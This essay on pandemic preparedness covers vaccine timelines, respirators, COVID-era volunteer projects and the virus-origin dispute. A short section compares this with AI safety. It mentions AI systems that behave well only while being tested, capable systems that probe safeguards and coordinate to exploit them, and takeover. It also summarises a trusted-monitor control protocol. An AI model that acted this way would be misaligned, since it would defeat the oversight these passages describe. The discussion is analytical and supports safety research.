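In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. For vaccines, this means having emergency authorisation and being ready for mass production. For COVID-19, 100 days after WHO's emergency declaration was 9 May 2020, when governments had reported fewer than 300,000 of the 7 million deaths they would eventually report. CEPI's *100 Days Mission* estimates that if developers had met this target, lower-middle-income countries alone might have had almost 800 million fewer infections by the end of 2021, and more than 15 million fewer hospital admissions. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, relies on donors who support the goal.

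Moderna made its first batch in 27 days. On a 100-day schedule, that would leave 73 days for testing and approval, which took 315 days in 2020. An ordinary efficacy trial would not fit in that time, so developers would have to make and test prototype vaccines for each dangerous family of viruses in advance, then adapt the closest one. Regulators would also need to accept signs of immunity, such as antibody levels, as evidence that a vaccine protects people.

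The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's latest progress report, the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), calls the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates had moved up a stage of human testing since the previous assessment. Research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in 2024. Funders spent only about $50 million that year on H5N1 bird flu, similar to the amounts for SARS and MERS before COVID-19. Spending on adaptable technologies that could help against an unknown disease rose by 21%, but much of that money came from the US government, which made deep cuts the following year.

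A real test came in May 2026, when WHO declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The virus is related to Ebola virus but had no approved vaccine. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response from inside CEPI. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of Oxford's vaccine for the first trials. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic. But no vaccine had been approved by day 100, and CEPI still needed $128 million to keep its programme on schedule.

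Efficacy testing of the Oxford vaccine began only on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. Testing started about 197 days after the emergency declaration, compared with 179 days for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. A trial of an existing vaccine against the related Ebola virus had started in October. The Congolese outbreak attracted far less money than COVID-19, and Lurie and Kelland describe local surveillance as too weak to support an effective rollout. These obstacles are serious, but many future outbreaks will also begin in poor countries with weak health systems.

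### The American retreat from mRNA

On 5 August 2025, HHS, the US health department, announced that BARDA would wind down its work on mRNA vaccines. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, although the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks that figure was probably the contracts' maximum value. A few late-stage contracts could continue, but BARDA would start no new mRNA projects. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. He promised to move the money to alternatives such as whole-virus vaccines.

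The vaccines' protection against infection faded within months and as new variants spread. But their protection against severe illness lasted longer, and preventing deaths matters most in a pandemic. Kennedy also overlooks mRNA's main advantage for preparedness, which is that manufacturers can quickly redesign a vaccine for a new virus. Still, the speed of the AstraZeneca and Sinopharm vaccines suggests that losing mRNA would slow a future response without severely weakening it.

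The government had already cancelled a larger project in May 2025, a $590 million award to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other potential pandemics, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna's candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines*. That December, CEPI committed up to $54.3 million, less than a tenth of the cancelled award, according to Bloomberg Government's *Moderna Gets Bird Flu Shot Funding After HHS Ends Contract* (2025). BioPharma Dive reports that Moderna has since begun a late-stage trial in about 4,000 adults and has promised to reserve a fifth of its production capacity for poorer countries in a pandemic.

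US policy since then has been inconsistent. *IAVI Awarded $36 Million From BARDA for Bundibugyo Virus Vaccine Development* (2026) announced new American money for an outbreak vaccine. The US State Department also helps fund CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, which includes an mRNA vaccine from Moderna. CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom for its work from 2027 to 2031. This money sustains the technology but leaves it dependent on a few donors, any of which could withdraw after an election.

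### Threats that could outrun a vaccine

COVID-19 cases doubled about every three days in several countries in March 2020. Unchecked growth at that rate would turn one infection into more than 8 billion in 100 days. Real epidemics spread more slowly than this because people stay at home or become immune, but even a vaccine developed in 100 days would depend on other defences to hold the disease back until it arrived. An attacker could leave even less time to respond by releasing a pathogen in many cities at once.

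Unlike a natural outbreak, a deliberate attack could also use a pathogen chosen because existing vaccines and prototypes don't cover it. Snyder-Beattie therefore considers it hopeless to prepare for deliberate threats one pathogen at a time. He doubts that even a vaccine against all coronaviruses, or a drug that works on many kinds of virus, would be broad enough to stop a determined adversary.

His example of a threat that a list would have missed is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in normal life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could spread through soil and dust as well as between people, so avoiding other people would not be enough protection.

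### Respirators, filters and germicidal light

Snyder-Beattie's alternative focuses on the routes into the body, which are far fewer than the possible pathogens. A germ that infects humans must enter through the lungs, the mouth, a break in the skin or a similar route. People can boil water, cook food and clean surfaces, but they have to breathe continuously and usually share their air. Rich countries have largely eliminated waterborne epidemics but still suffer respiratory ones. He therefore expects most catastrophic biological risk to come through the air. He also estimates that over 95% of existential biological risk comes from agents that attack human bodies directly, rather than crops or the environment.

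The plan is to protect people with equipment that blocks any airborne germ, and use the time gained to develop vaccines and make buildings safer. Snyder-Beattie once thought surviving something like mirror bacteria might require airlocks and spacesuits. He now thinks that existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household, and that philanthropists might be able to afford protection for tens of millions of people, including essential workers.

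The cost depends heavily on the equipment. A reusable rubber half-mask with filters sells for roughly $30, so masks for 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion at retail prices, not counting spare filters, storage and fitting. Powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a hood or mask, often cost $1,000 or more. At that price, equipping the same workers would cost at least $50 billion, far beyond any biosecurity donor's budget.

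Respirators can protect the people who wear them even if the epidemic continues, which is why a stockpile could keep power stations and food supplies running. Stopping the epidemic is harder. In a simple model:

new infections per case = infections per case without respirators × (1 − share of risky contacts covered × protection from the respirator)

An epidemic shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If respirators block 95% of infections, people would have to wear them during 70% of risky contacts to stop a virus that otherwise spreads to three people per case. For a virus that spreads to eight, the share rises to 92%. Coverage this high would be hard to maintain because people take masks off to eat, sleep and spend time with their families. In a large trial in Bangladesh during COVID-19, free masks and intensive promotion raised mask-wearing from 13% to only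 42%. A far deadlier disease would presumably frighten more people into wearing them.

Filters and germicidal lights partly avoid this problem because they work without anyone's cooperation. Ord points out that surprisingly little COVID-19 transmission occurred on planes, even between people sitting near each other, and he attributes much of this to the planes' ventilation and filters. He is also optimistic about far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that may kill germs in occupied rooms without harming skin or eyes. Cleaner air would also reduce colds and flu in normal years, which gives building owners a reason to install the equipment before a pandemic.

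The evidence that these methods prevent disease in ordinary buildings is weaker. Laboratory tests show that far-UVC quickly kills airborne microbes, but researchers are still studying its long-term safety and the ozone that the lamps produce. A randomised trial of conventional germicidal lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found about 9% fewer respiratory infections, but the difference could be due to chance. The lamps covered only shared areas, so residents could still infect one another elsewhere. Nobody has tested whether a city could keep functioning for months with respirators and filters, as the plan would require in the worst case.

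Physical defences are therefore a promising engineering project, but they lack a record like that of vaccines, and the vaccines' success in 2020 is only indirect evidence for them. However, many of the remaining questions are practical ones that donors could pay to answer, such as how long a worker can tolerate a respirator or how cheaply a factory can make one.

### Does AI safety have an equivalent?

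Vaccine developers in 2020 knew what success would look like and which steps led to it, so extra money could speed up their work. People who doubt that AI safety is tractable argue that it has no comparable list of steps. Nobody has shown how to make an AI system much more capable than its makers reliably do what they want, so there is no known method for extra money to speed up. Testing AI systems is also less reliable than testing vaccines, because an AI system, unlike a virus, might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

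Safety research can also make AI more powerful. Partly to make AI safer, researchers developed a way to train models on people's ratings of their answers, and this method then helped turn language models into popular products. Clean air research does not have this drawback, because a better filter does not help anyone build a weapon.

The case for optimism is that AI safety may not need anything as complete as a vaccine. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a model might be trying to cause harm and tested ways to limit what it could do. In one, a weaker but trusted model checks the stronger model's work and sends the most suspicious pieces to humans. This is more like a respirator than a vaccine, because it blocks routes to harm without requiring anyone to understand the threat in detail. Researchers can measure how well it works by having one team attack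 it, and improve it with more money and staff.

Ord adds that part of the problem has become easier. Earlier AI systems that learned by playing games had no information about human values, whereas language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong. He thinks the remaining challenge is making them care about those values. This is progress, but a system with this information can still be unsafe, just as people who know right from wrong can still do harm.

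The comparison with respirators weakens as AI systems become more capable, because a capable system, unlike a virus, could search for weaknesses in its safeguards, and copies of it might cooperate to exploit them. Vaccine developers began work after COVID-19 had appeared and still saved many lives, but a defence against AI would be useless if it were developed after a system had taken permanent control. The fastest engineered pandemics pose a similar problem, but governments could prepare for them by stockpiling respirators now. No one yet knows which AI safeguards would work against much more capable systems.

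## How much did small funders and volunteers achieve during the pandemic?

Governments and drug companies paid for most of the response to COVID-19. A few private funders and volunteer groups tried to fill the gaps, mostly on budgets of $1 million to $50 million. Donors to biosecurity and AI safety often work on a similar scale, so these efforts give some idea of what an extra dollar can do when much larger institutions are slow.

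### Fast Grants

According to Fortune (2023), Fast Grants began with a five-minute call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen. At the time, leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on the new virus. Collison, Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched the fund about ten days after having the idea, and later described it in the online magazine Future. The application form took less than half an hour, and the first successful applicants heard back within 48 hours, compared with the 200 to 600 days NIH typically takes.

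The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week. During 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging roughly $190,000 each. Four part-time staff and 20 reviewers ran the whole programme.

Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports a survey of grant recipients. Of the 81 who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped up their work by a few months. The sample is small, though, and scientists have reason to be generous about a funder they may need again. The founders think it quite possible that most recipients would have found money eventually. Their best guess is that some important work happened about six months sooner, and they accept that Fast Grants did not speed up the vaccines.

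Some of the work was useful. A Yale team showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs, which were scarce and needed trained staff. Grants to laboratories helped the United States increase the number of virus genomes it sequenced about sixfold around the start of 2021, when new variants were spreading.

The largest grant has a more mixed record. It went to TOGETHER, a trial of existing drugs, which reported fewer hospital admissions among patients who took the antidepressant fluvoxamine, according to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. Offord's *What’s the Evidence for Fluvoxamine in COVID-19?* reports that the US drug regulator declined to authorise fluvoxamine for COVID-19 and that a later trial found no benefit. TOGETHER also found that ivermectin, a popular but unproven treatment, did not reduce hospital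 admissions.

Fast funding could not remove every delay. The founders of Fast Grants funded several American drug trials, but very few took place, largely because university ethics boards were slow to approve them. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which had government funding and access to the country's public hospitals, showed by June 2020 that a cheap steroid prevented deaths among the sickest patients. That result was probably worth more than anything Fast Grants supported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* also argues that private citizens cannot keep raising enough money to do this job. The Fast Grants budget was about a thousandth of NIH's annual spending.

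### Counting tests

On 4 March 2020, two journalists at *The Atlantic* emailed every US state to ask how many people it had tested, because the CDC had stopped publishing a national figure. A few days later they founded the COVID Tracking Project with an editor and a data scientist. Volunteers copied numbers from state health departments every day and tried to reconcile the states' different counting methods. According to Campus Technology's *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021), the founders had planned to work for a couple of weeks at most, but they continued for a year.

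Two of them explain in The Atlantic's *Why the Pandemic Experts Failed* (2021) that they had assumed the government had these figures and only needed a push to publish them. They learned otherwise in May, when the CDC published a poor dashboard of its own and the White House reproduced one of the project's charts. By the end, the volunteers had tallied 363 million tests and 515,148 deaths. The project had more than 800 volunteers and staff (UCSF Library, *The COVID Tracking Project Archive*), and foundations paid for up to 30 contractors (Duryee and Miller, 2023, *COVID Tracking Project records*).

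Americans would have had some national data without the project. A team at Johns Hopkins University was already running a dashboard of cases and deaths, which cost $13 million and drew 2.5 billion views, according to Michigan Public (2023). The volunteers mainly added the number of tests, without which nobody could tell whether a low case count meant few infections or little testing. *America’s Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (Route Fifty, 2021) reports that the federal government's replacement took just over a year to cover every state, so the project probably supplied that number months earlier than anyone else would have.

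Nobody has measured how many lives the data saved. Officials in two administrations used the data, but the United States still had more deaths than similar countries.

### Finding vaccines

In mid-January 2021, California had used only 27% of the vaccine doses it had received. Elderly people were making dozens of calls to find a dose, and the state had no website listing where the doses were. Patrick McKenzie, an American software engineer living in Tokyo, suggested on Twitter that someone build one. He became chief executive of the group that formed, VaccinateCA, and wrote about it in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022).

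Volunteers telephoned pharmacists, asked whether they had vaccine and who could get it, and published the answers. On the first day, about 70 volunteers made 125 calls and found 24 sites with doses. In San Bernardino County, a volunteer noticed that the county's booking site listed none of the 13 branches of one pharmacy chain, although they had the vaccine. A pharmacist rang the county, and more than 500 unused doses became available within about half an hour.

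VaccinateCA spent about $1.2 million, half on about ten staff and half on call centres. Its largest effect probably came through Google, which began showing its data to Californians on 2 March. Google previously had reliable information on 127 vaccination sites in the state, and VaccinateCA added about 5,000. The federal government launched a national website on 4 May, and according to McKenzie, it initially left out about half the country's doses. California's official booking system cost more than $50 million in 2021 and could not show available appointments until early March.

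McKenzie estimates in Complex Systems' *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten* that the effort probably saved a few thousand lives. He uses the rule of thumb that giving 10,000 doses one day earlier saves one life, and he believes the partnership with Google alone gained "many millions" of these dose-days. The rule looks too generous. In the worst weeks of January 2021, COVID-19 killed about 3,000 Americans a day, roughly four fifths of them among the 54 million people aged 65 or over. Someone in that group had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of dying of COVID-19 each day, less than half the 1 in 10,000 implied by the rule. By April, daily deaths had fallen by about three quarters, and most people getting vaccinated were younger.

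On these figures, ten million dose-days would have saved about 450 lives at the January rate and fewer later, plus some from preventing onward infections. A few hundred lives therefore seems more likely than a few thousand. Even at 300 lives, the cost would be about $4,000 per life, close to that of the best global health charities, excluding the value of the volunteers' time.

### Projects that needed permission

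The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs across the city since 2018, with money from Bill Gates's private office. Early in 2020, its researchers asked to test the swabs for the new coronavirus. Officials refused because the laboratory had no licence to diagnose patients and the participants had agreed only to research on flu. The team began testing anyway on 25 February and within days found an infected teenager who had not travelled abroad. The case was some of the first evidence that the virus was spreading within the United States. The following week, regulators told the researchers to stop testing.

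The discovery came only a day or two early, since doctors were about to identify an outbreak at a nursing home in nearby Kirkland. Permission in January might not have gained much more time, because when the team later tested its stored swabs, it found no infections from before about 20 February. But the study was already running, with a laboratory and a supply of samples, so it produced results within days of starting to test. In a city where the virus had arrived earlier, the same system could have gained weeks.

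1Day Sooner, a non-profit founded in spring 2020, campaigned for human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. Such a trial needs perhaps a hundred people instead of tens of thousands, because researchers don't have to wait for participants to catch the disease. The group signed up more than 38,000 volunteers.

The British government agreed to fund a challenge programme in October 2020, but the first volunteer was not infected until March 2021, three months after Britain had authorised a vaccine. He had signed up almost a year earlier and heard nothing until 23 December, according to The Japan Times (2022). The study aimed to find a safe dose of virus for later trials and did not test a vaccine. Researchers exposed 36 young adults to the virus and infected 18 of them without serious harm, with virus and early symptoms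 appearing after an average of 42 hours, according to Imperial College London's *COVID-19 human challenge study reveals detailed insights into infection*. The results also showed that rapid home tests identified most infectious people, according to the research network HIC-Vac.

An earlier start might not have helped much either. The British team took about five months to infect its first volunteer after winning government money. If it had won the money in April 2020, it would have begun looking for a safe dose in September, about two months before Pfizer had its efficacy result on 9 November. Regulators would also have wanted safety data from thousands of people. The campaign's main benefit may come in a future pandemic, if researchers can prepare the virus and get ethical approval more quickly.

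### The specialists that effective altruists had funded

Biosecurity groups with years of funding from effective altruists should have been better placed than any volunteer to respond to COVID-19. Halstead asked members of the movement's online forum whether they had been, in *How well did EA-funded biorisk organisations do on Covid?* Most of that funding came from Open Philanthropy. By December 2020, the movement's Long-Term Future Fund had made only five pandemic grants, totalling $114,000, and had given about 19 times as much to AI.

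Much of the criticism fell on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In a February 2020 lecture, Amesh Adalja, a doctor at the centre, said that the virus could not be contained and that wearing masks would be going overboard. Others there advised against homemade masks in early March and reversed this by the end of the month. Commenters also pointed out that the Global Health Security Index, which the centre helped to produce, had given countries credit for avoiding travel restrictions. (One commenter praised the centre for the famous Johns Hopkins dashboard, but another group at the university built it.)

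Defenders replied that the centre's director had called for more protective equipment in January 2020, and that a 2018 report from the centre had listed a form of mRNA vaccine among about 15 promising technologies. They also thought the centre should be judged against other organisations that influence policy, since nearly everyone gave some poor advice in February 2020. Some outsiders did do better, such as the New England Complex Systems Institute, which urged limits on international travel in January 2020, according to a commenter in *Which non EA funded organisations did well on Covid*. But people remember the amateurs who were right more easily than those who were wrong, and nobody in the debate had compared the full range of advice from both groups.

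The evidence suggests that the centre's public advice was about as good as that of mainstream experts. This is a disappointing return on funding meant to better prepare the world for a pandemic, though most of the grants paid for long-term policy research and training, whose effects are harder to see.

### Lobbying and the Flynn campaign

Effective altruists in Britain and the United States drew opposite conclusions from the pandemic about how easily they could influence government. One British participant, who had worked on policy during the pandemic, concluded that government was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. A small group attached to the UK Parliament reported that it had helped bring about a new committee on extreme risks and that its paper on the lessons of COVID-19 had interested officials. Americans in the same debate complained that years of effort had achieved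 almost nothing.

The British group had asked for a parliamentary inquiry, which costs little and creates few opponents, whereas the Americans had asked for the $30 billion for preparedness that Congress dropped. The British account also comes from people describing their own success.

Guarding Against Pandemics was the main American group lobbying for that money. Gabe Bankman-Fried ran it, and its chief backer was his brother Sam, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sam also funded a political committee, Protect Our Future, which spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn in a 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. Flynn had researched AI policy and pandemic risk but had never held office. He came second with about 18% of the vote, behind Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who won about 37%. The committee had spent over $750 for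 each vote he received, and the outside spending became an issue in the race.

The family's network also spent about $12 million on a proposed California tax to fund pandemic detection, but the proposal never reached voters. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Guarding Against Pandemics lost its main backer. A jury later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud.

This is weaker evidence against lobbying than it looks. Campaigns for major laws often take six to ten years, and this one had about two. Lobbyists may have helped create the permanent White House office for pandemic policy, although nobody has shown that they did. Flynn's defeat is better evidence about the limits of money in a local race than about whether voters care about pandemics.

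### What the successes had in common

Many people think these cases show that small groups do best when they supply information, speed or coordination that governments lack, and worst when success depends on legislation or mass manufacturing.

| Effort | Cost | What it supplied | Who else had to agree | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | Over $50 million | Quick research money | Ethics boards, for drug trials | Some work about six months sooner |
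| COVID Tracking Project | Up to 30 contractors, hundreds of volunteers | National testing data | Nobody | Months of data the government lacked |
| VaccinateCA | $1.2 million | Locations of doses | Nobody at first, then Google | Perhaps hundreds of lives |
| Seattle Flu Study | Private funding | Early detection | Health regulators | A day or two of warning |
| 1Day Sooner | Small campaign, with government paying for trials | Volunteers for challenge trials | Government, regulators and an ethics committee | None for the first vaccines |
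| Flynn campaign | Over $10 million | Support for a candidate | Voters | None |

The cases only partly fit that reading. Whether a group needed permission explains the results better than the type of work it did. The Seattle researchers supplied the information that the government lacked, but regulators stopped them. 1Day Sooner offered speed and needed no new law, but it could do little until the government, regulators and an ethics committee agreed. The COVID Tracking Project needed only public websites, and VaccinateCA found that pharmacists would tell any caller what they had in stock. Both groups could therefore build a working product without permission and show it to larger institutions that already wanted it.

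The claim about manufacturing is untested here, because none of these groups tried to make anything on a large scale. The sample is also biased towards success, because volunteers started many projects in 2020 and the ones that achieved nothing rarely left a written history.

### The value of an extra dollar

VaccinateCA cost about a ninth of what Flynn's supporters spent and almost certainly did more good, but a donor could not have repeated that success by funding more groups like it. California needed only one list of vaccine sites, so a second would have added little. Cheap opportunities like this also appear mostly during an emergency, when donors have no time to look for them. McKenzie spent about half his time over five months raising money. One funder turned VaccinateCA down after weeks or months of applications, partly because the group would leave no lasting institution behind.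 VaccinateCA laid off its staff two months earlier than planned when promised grants went elsewhere.

This is a reason for biosecurity donors to keep an emergency fund with simple rules, and to pay in advance for systems that would already be running when an outbreak began, as the Seattle study was. Getting regulators' approval beforehand may matter as much as having the equipment. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* also suggests that a narrow focus on the very worst pathogens leaves useful work unfunded, such as methods for tracing who engineered a pathogen. These measures might not help in a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. VaccinateCA relied on open pharmacies and working telephones, so donors who worry mainly about such a severe pandemic may still do better to buy respirators.

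In AI, companies control the models, the computing power and most of the relevant data, so small groups cannot build much of what matters. But they have had influence by measuring what AI models can do. SecureBio helped create the virology test that OpenAI's o3 passed in 2025, and several leading companies have used the test to judge how dangerous their own models are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete without help, and people often cite its results in debates about how fast AI is progressing.

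Anyone can test a public AI model, just as anyone could ask a pharmacy whether it had vaccines. Outsiders can study an unreleased model only if someone else allows it, as was the case with the Seattle swabs. AI companies also have less incentive to help. Google and most pharmacists wanted patients to find vaccines, while an AI company may lose money if an evaluator finds its product dangerous. More funding for independent testing can therefore produce new information quickly, but its value depends on whether evaluators can get access and whether anyone can make a company act on the results.

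## What does the dispute over COVID-19's origin show about scientists judging their own field?

Virologists know more than anyone else about where new viruses come from. They also had the most to lose if COVID-19 turned out to have escaped from a laboratory, because research like theirs would then have caused some 20 million deaths. Anyone trying to reduce catastrophic risks faces the same difficulty, since the people who best understand a dangerous technology usually work with it. Virologists could be right about where the virus came from and still have misled people about how sure they were.

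### The market and the laboratory

On the natural account, a bat coronavirus reached people in Wuhan either directly or through another animal, probably one that traders sold for food or fur. On the laboratory account, someone caught the virus during research, most likely at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. That person might have been collecting samples, growing a natural virus or working with an altered one. (US intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.)

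The best evidence for a natural origin is where the first patients lived. One of two papers published in *Science* in 2022 mapped the homes of more than 150 people who fell ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market, even those of patients with no known connection to it. The two papers concluded, as Michigan Public reported, that the virus most likely jumped to people from a caged wild animal at the market. A 2024 study in *Cell* found traces of the virus and of animals that can catch it, such as raccoon dogs, in the same part of the market.

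This evidence has gaps. Doctors looked for early cases partly by asking about the market, which could have exaggerated the cluster. The second *Science* paper argued that the virus had jumped to people at least twice, but a later correction to its code greatly weakened the statistical support for this claim. Finding viral and animal traces in the same stall does not prove that the animal was infected. When the virologist Jesse Bloom reanalysed the samples, he found more viral material alongside fish, which cannot catch the virus, than alongside raccoon dogs. Gounder writes in *What Fauci's diary says about COVID's origins, schools, and boosters* that Chinese authorities removed the live animals in the first days of January 2020 and left most of them untested.

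The case for a laboratory accident depends on what researchers in Wuhan were doing. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that paid for some of the Wuhan institute's work, asked the US military's research agency to fund a joint project called DEFUSE. The proposal included inserting a furin cleavage site into bat coronaviruses. A furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the spike protein that an enzyme in human cells can cut, which helps the virus get in. SARS-CoV-2 has one, and none of its known close relatives does. The agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead. DRASTIC, a loose group of amateur investigators whom Eban (2021) profiled in *Viral Inflection*, made the proposal public in 2021.

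There is also no evidence that the institute had SARS-CoV-2, or any virus close enough to have become it. Furin sites have evolved naturally in more distantly related coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS. The closest published relatives of SARS-CoV-2 come from bats in Laos and southern China, more than 1,000 kilometres from Wuhan. The wildlife trade could have brought infected animals to the city, and the institute's researchers could have brought samples.

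Each side argues that the other's account requires an unlikely coincidence. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the market studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a leaked virus would produce its first cluster at the market, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). For a natural origin, the coincidence is that the outbreak began in the city with the best-known bat coronavirus laboratory. Wuhan has about 11 million of China's 1.4 billion people, so if a natural outbreak were equally likely to begin near any of them, the chance of its beginning in Wuhan would be about 1 in 130.

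At face value, the market coincidence is about 80 times less likely to have happened by chance, but both numbers are rough. A large city with wildlife markets is a likelier starting point than a village, and a crowded market is a likelier place than most for a leaked virus to take off. In June 2020, for example, an outbreak in Beijing centred on a wholesale food market, months after the virus had begun spreading between people. If the true chance for the Wuhan market were nearer 1 in 100, the two coincidences would be about equally unlikely, and the answer would depend on how often each kind of outbreak happens in general.

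### What officials concluded, and the documents of 2026

In June 2025, after more than three years of work, WHO's 27-member advisory group on new pathogens reported that the weight of available evidence suggested spillover from animals (WHO, 2025). The group could not exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. One member resigned just before publication, and three others asked WHO to remove their names from the report.

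American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. After a review in 2021, most favoured natural spillover with low confidence, according to UNMC, a medical centre at the University of Nebraska. The FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy came to the same view in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. Michigan Public's *Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Rand Paul Senate hearing* (2026) explains that, in official usage, low confidence can mean that the information is scant, questionable or fragmented. The number of agencies on each side is therefore weak evidence of where the virus came from.

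The Trump administration has gone much further. In 2025 it took down some government websites with COVID-19 information and put up the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), which presents a leak as the established cause. On 18 June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, declassified more records. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists 67 items, starting with a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the laboratory argued that the Wuhan institute had the capabilities and research activities that a leak of a modified virus would have required. This is evidence that a leak was possible, which few informed people disputed by 2026.

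ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) nevertheless said that American-funded research in Wuhan was "widely viewed" as the source of a leak. It also accused Fauci, who headed the infectious disease institute NIAID until 2022, of manipulating intelligence assessments. Even U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of risky virus research, wrote that the accusation went beyond what the documents appear to show. The index does list a July 2021 email with the subject "Covid origins - Dr. Fauci recommendations", so officials seem to have sought advice from Fauci, whose agency had funded work in Wuhan. A few days later, one official wrote "Not Fauci" in a discussion of outside reviewers for the assessment, according to emails that ODNI (2026) released.

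In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul, who has long accused Fauci of hiding evidence of a leak, published more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's private diary. The diary is useful as a record of what scientists were telling one another in early 2020. It contains no new information about where the virus came from, as ABC7's *4 takeaways from Dr. Anthony Fauci's journals ahead of his Senate testimony* points out.

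### A letter and a paper

On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet* published a letter in which 27 scientists supported Chinese colleagues and condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They declared no competing interests. Emails released under public records laws later showed that Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, had drafted the letter and organised the signatures. He had suggested to Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher in North Carolina who also worked with the Wuhan institute, that neither of them should sign the letter, to distance it from them. Baric agreed that signing would look self-serving and did not sign, but Daszak eventually did.

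The letter listed Daszak's employer but not its financial link to the institute, and *The Lancet* took 16 months to publish a fuller disclosure. In the meantime, he was the only American on the team that WHO sent to China in early 2021. The team dismissed a leak as unlikely without access to the institute's databases, according to KFF Health News.

Some of the theories circulating in February 2020 were absurd, and Chinese scientists were receiving threats. But the letter also treated the possibility of an ordinary laboratory accident as a conspiracy theory, when nobody had investigated it.

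The more influential publication was "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", which Kristian Andersen and four other specialists published in *Nature Medicine* on 17 March 2020. They argued that the virus's features could have evolved naturally and wrote that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. By January 2022, readers had opened the paper more than 5.6 million times, according to The Intercept (2022).

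Six weeks before publication, several of its authors had thought differently. On 31 January, Andersen told Fauci that parts of the genome looked potentially engineered. A conference call followed the next day. *Did Fauci's private diary entries contradict his public stances* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Fauci wrote in his diary that nine of the 11 scientists on the call considered deliberate insertion possible. On 2 February, Andersen wrote to his co-authors that a lab escape was very likely because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this type of work. In mid-April, a month after the paper came out, he told them he was still not fully convinced that the virus had never been cultured in a laboratory.

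Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry defended the paper before Congress in July 2023. They said they had changed their minds because of the evidence and nobody had pressed them to. In February 2020, researchers had described pangolin coronaviruses whose spike attached to human cells with almost the same structure as that of SARS-CoV-2, so one of the features that had looked engineered existed in nature. They had also acknowledged in the paper that it was impossible at the time to prove or disprove the different theories of the virus's origin. Gounder, a doctor who reviewed the diary, thinks science worked properly in this case, because the people who first suspected engineering later collected data and published it.

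That defence explains why the authors moved away from the idea that the virus was engineered, but not why they were so dismissive of every other kind of accident. The pangolin viruses lacked the furin site, and they had no bearing on whether a researcher had caught a natural virus from a sample. The April messages suggest Andersen's real view was closer to "unlikely, but we can't exclude it". The paper would have held up much better if it had said that.

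### Interest, loyalty or expertise

Critics usually accuse the scientists of protecting their grants. Two other explanations are that they were defending colleagues from political attack, and that they knew the subject and judged it correctly. More than one of these can be true of the same scientist, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right | What would count against it |
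|---|---|---|
| Financial or career interest | Scientists with the most at stake are the surest of a natural origin | Equally expert people with nothing at stake agree with them |
| Loyalty to colleagues under attack | Public certainty follows the politics, and private doubts remain | Private messages match public statements |
| Expertise | Views change when new data arrive, whoever employs the scientist | Specialists ignore or do not know the evidence against them |

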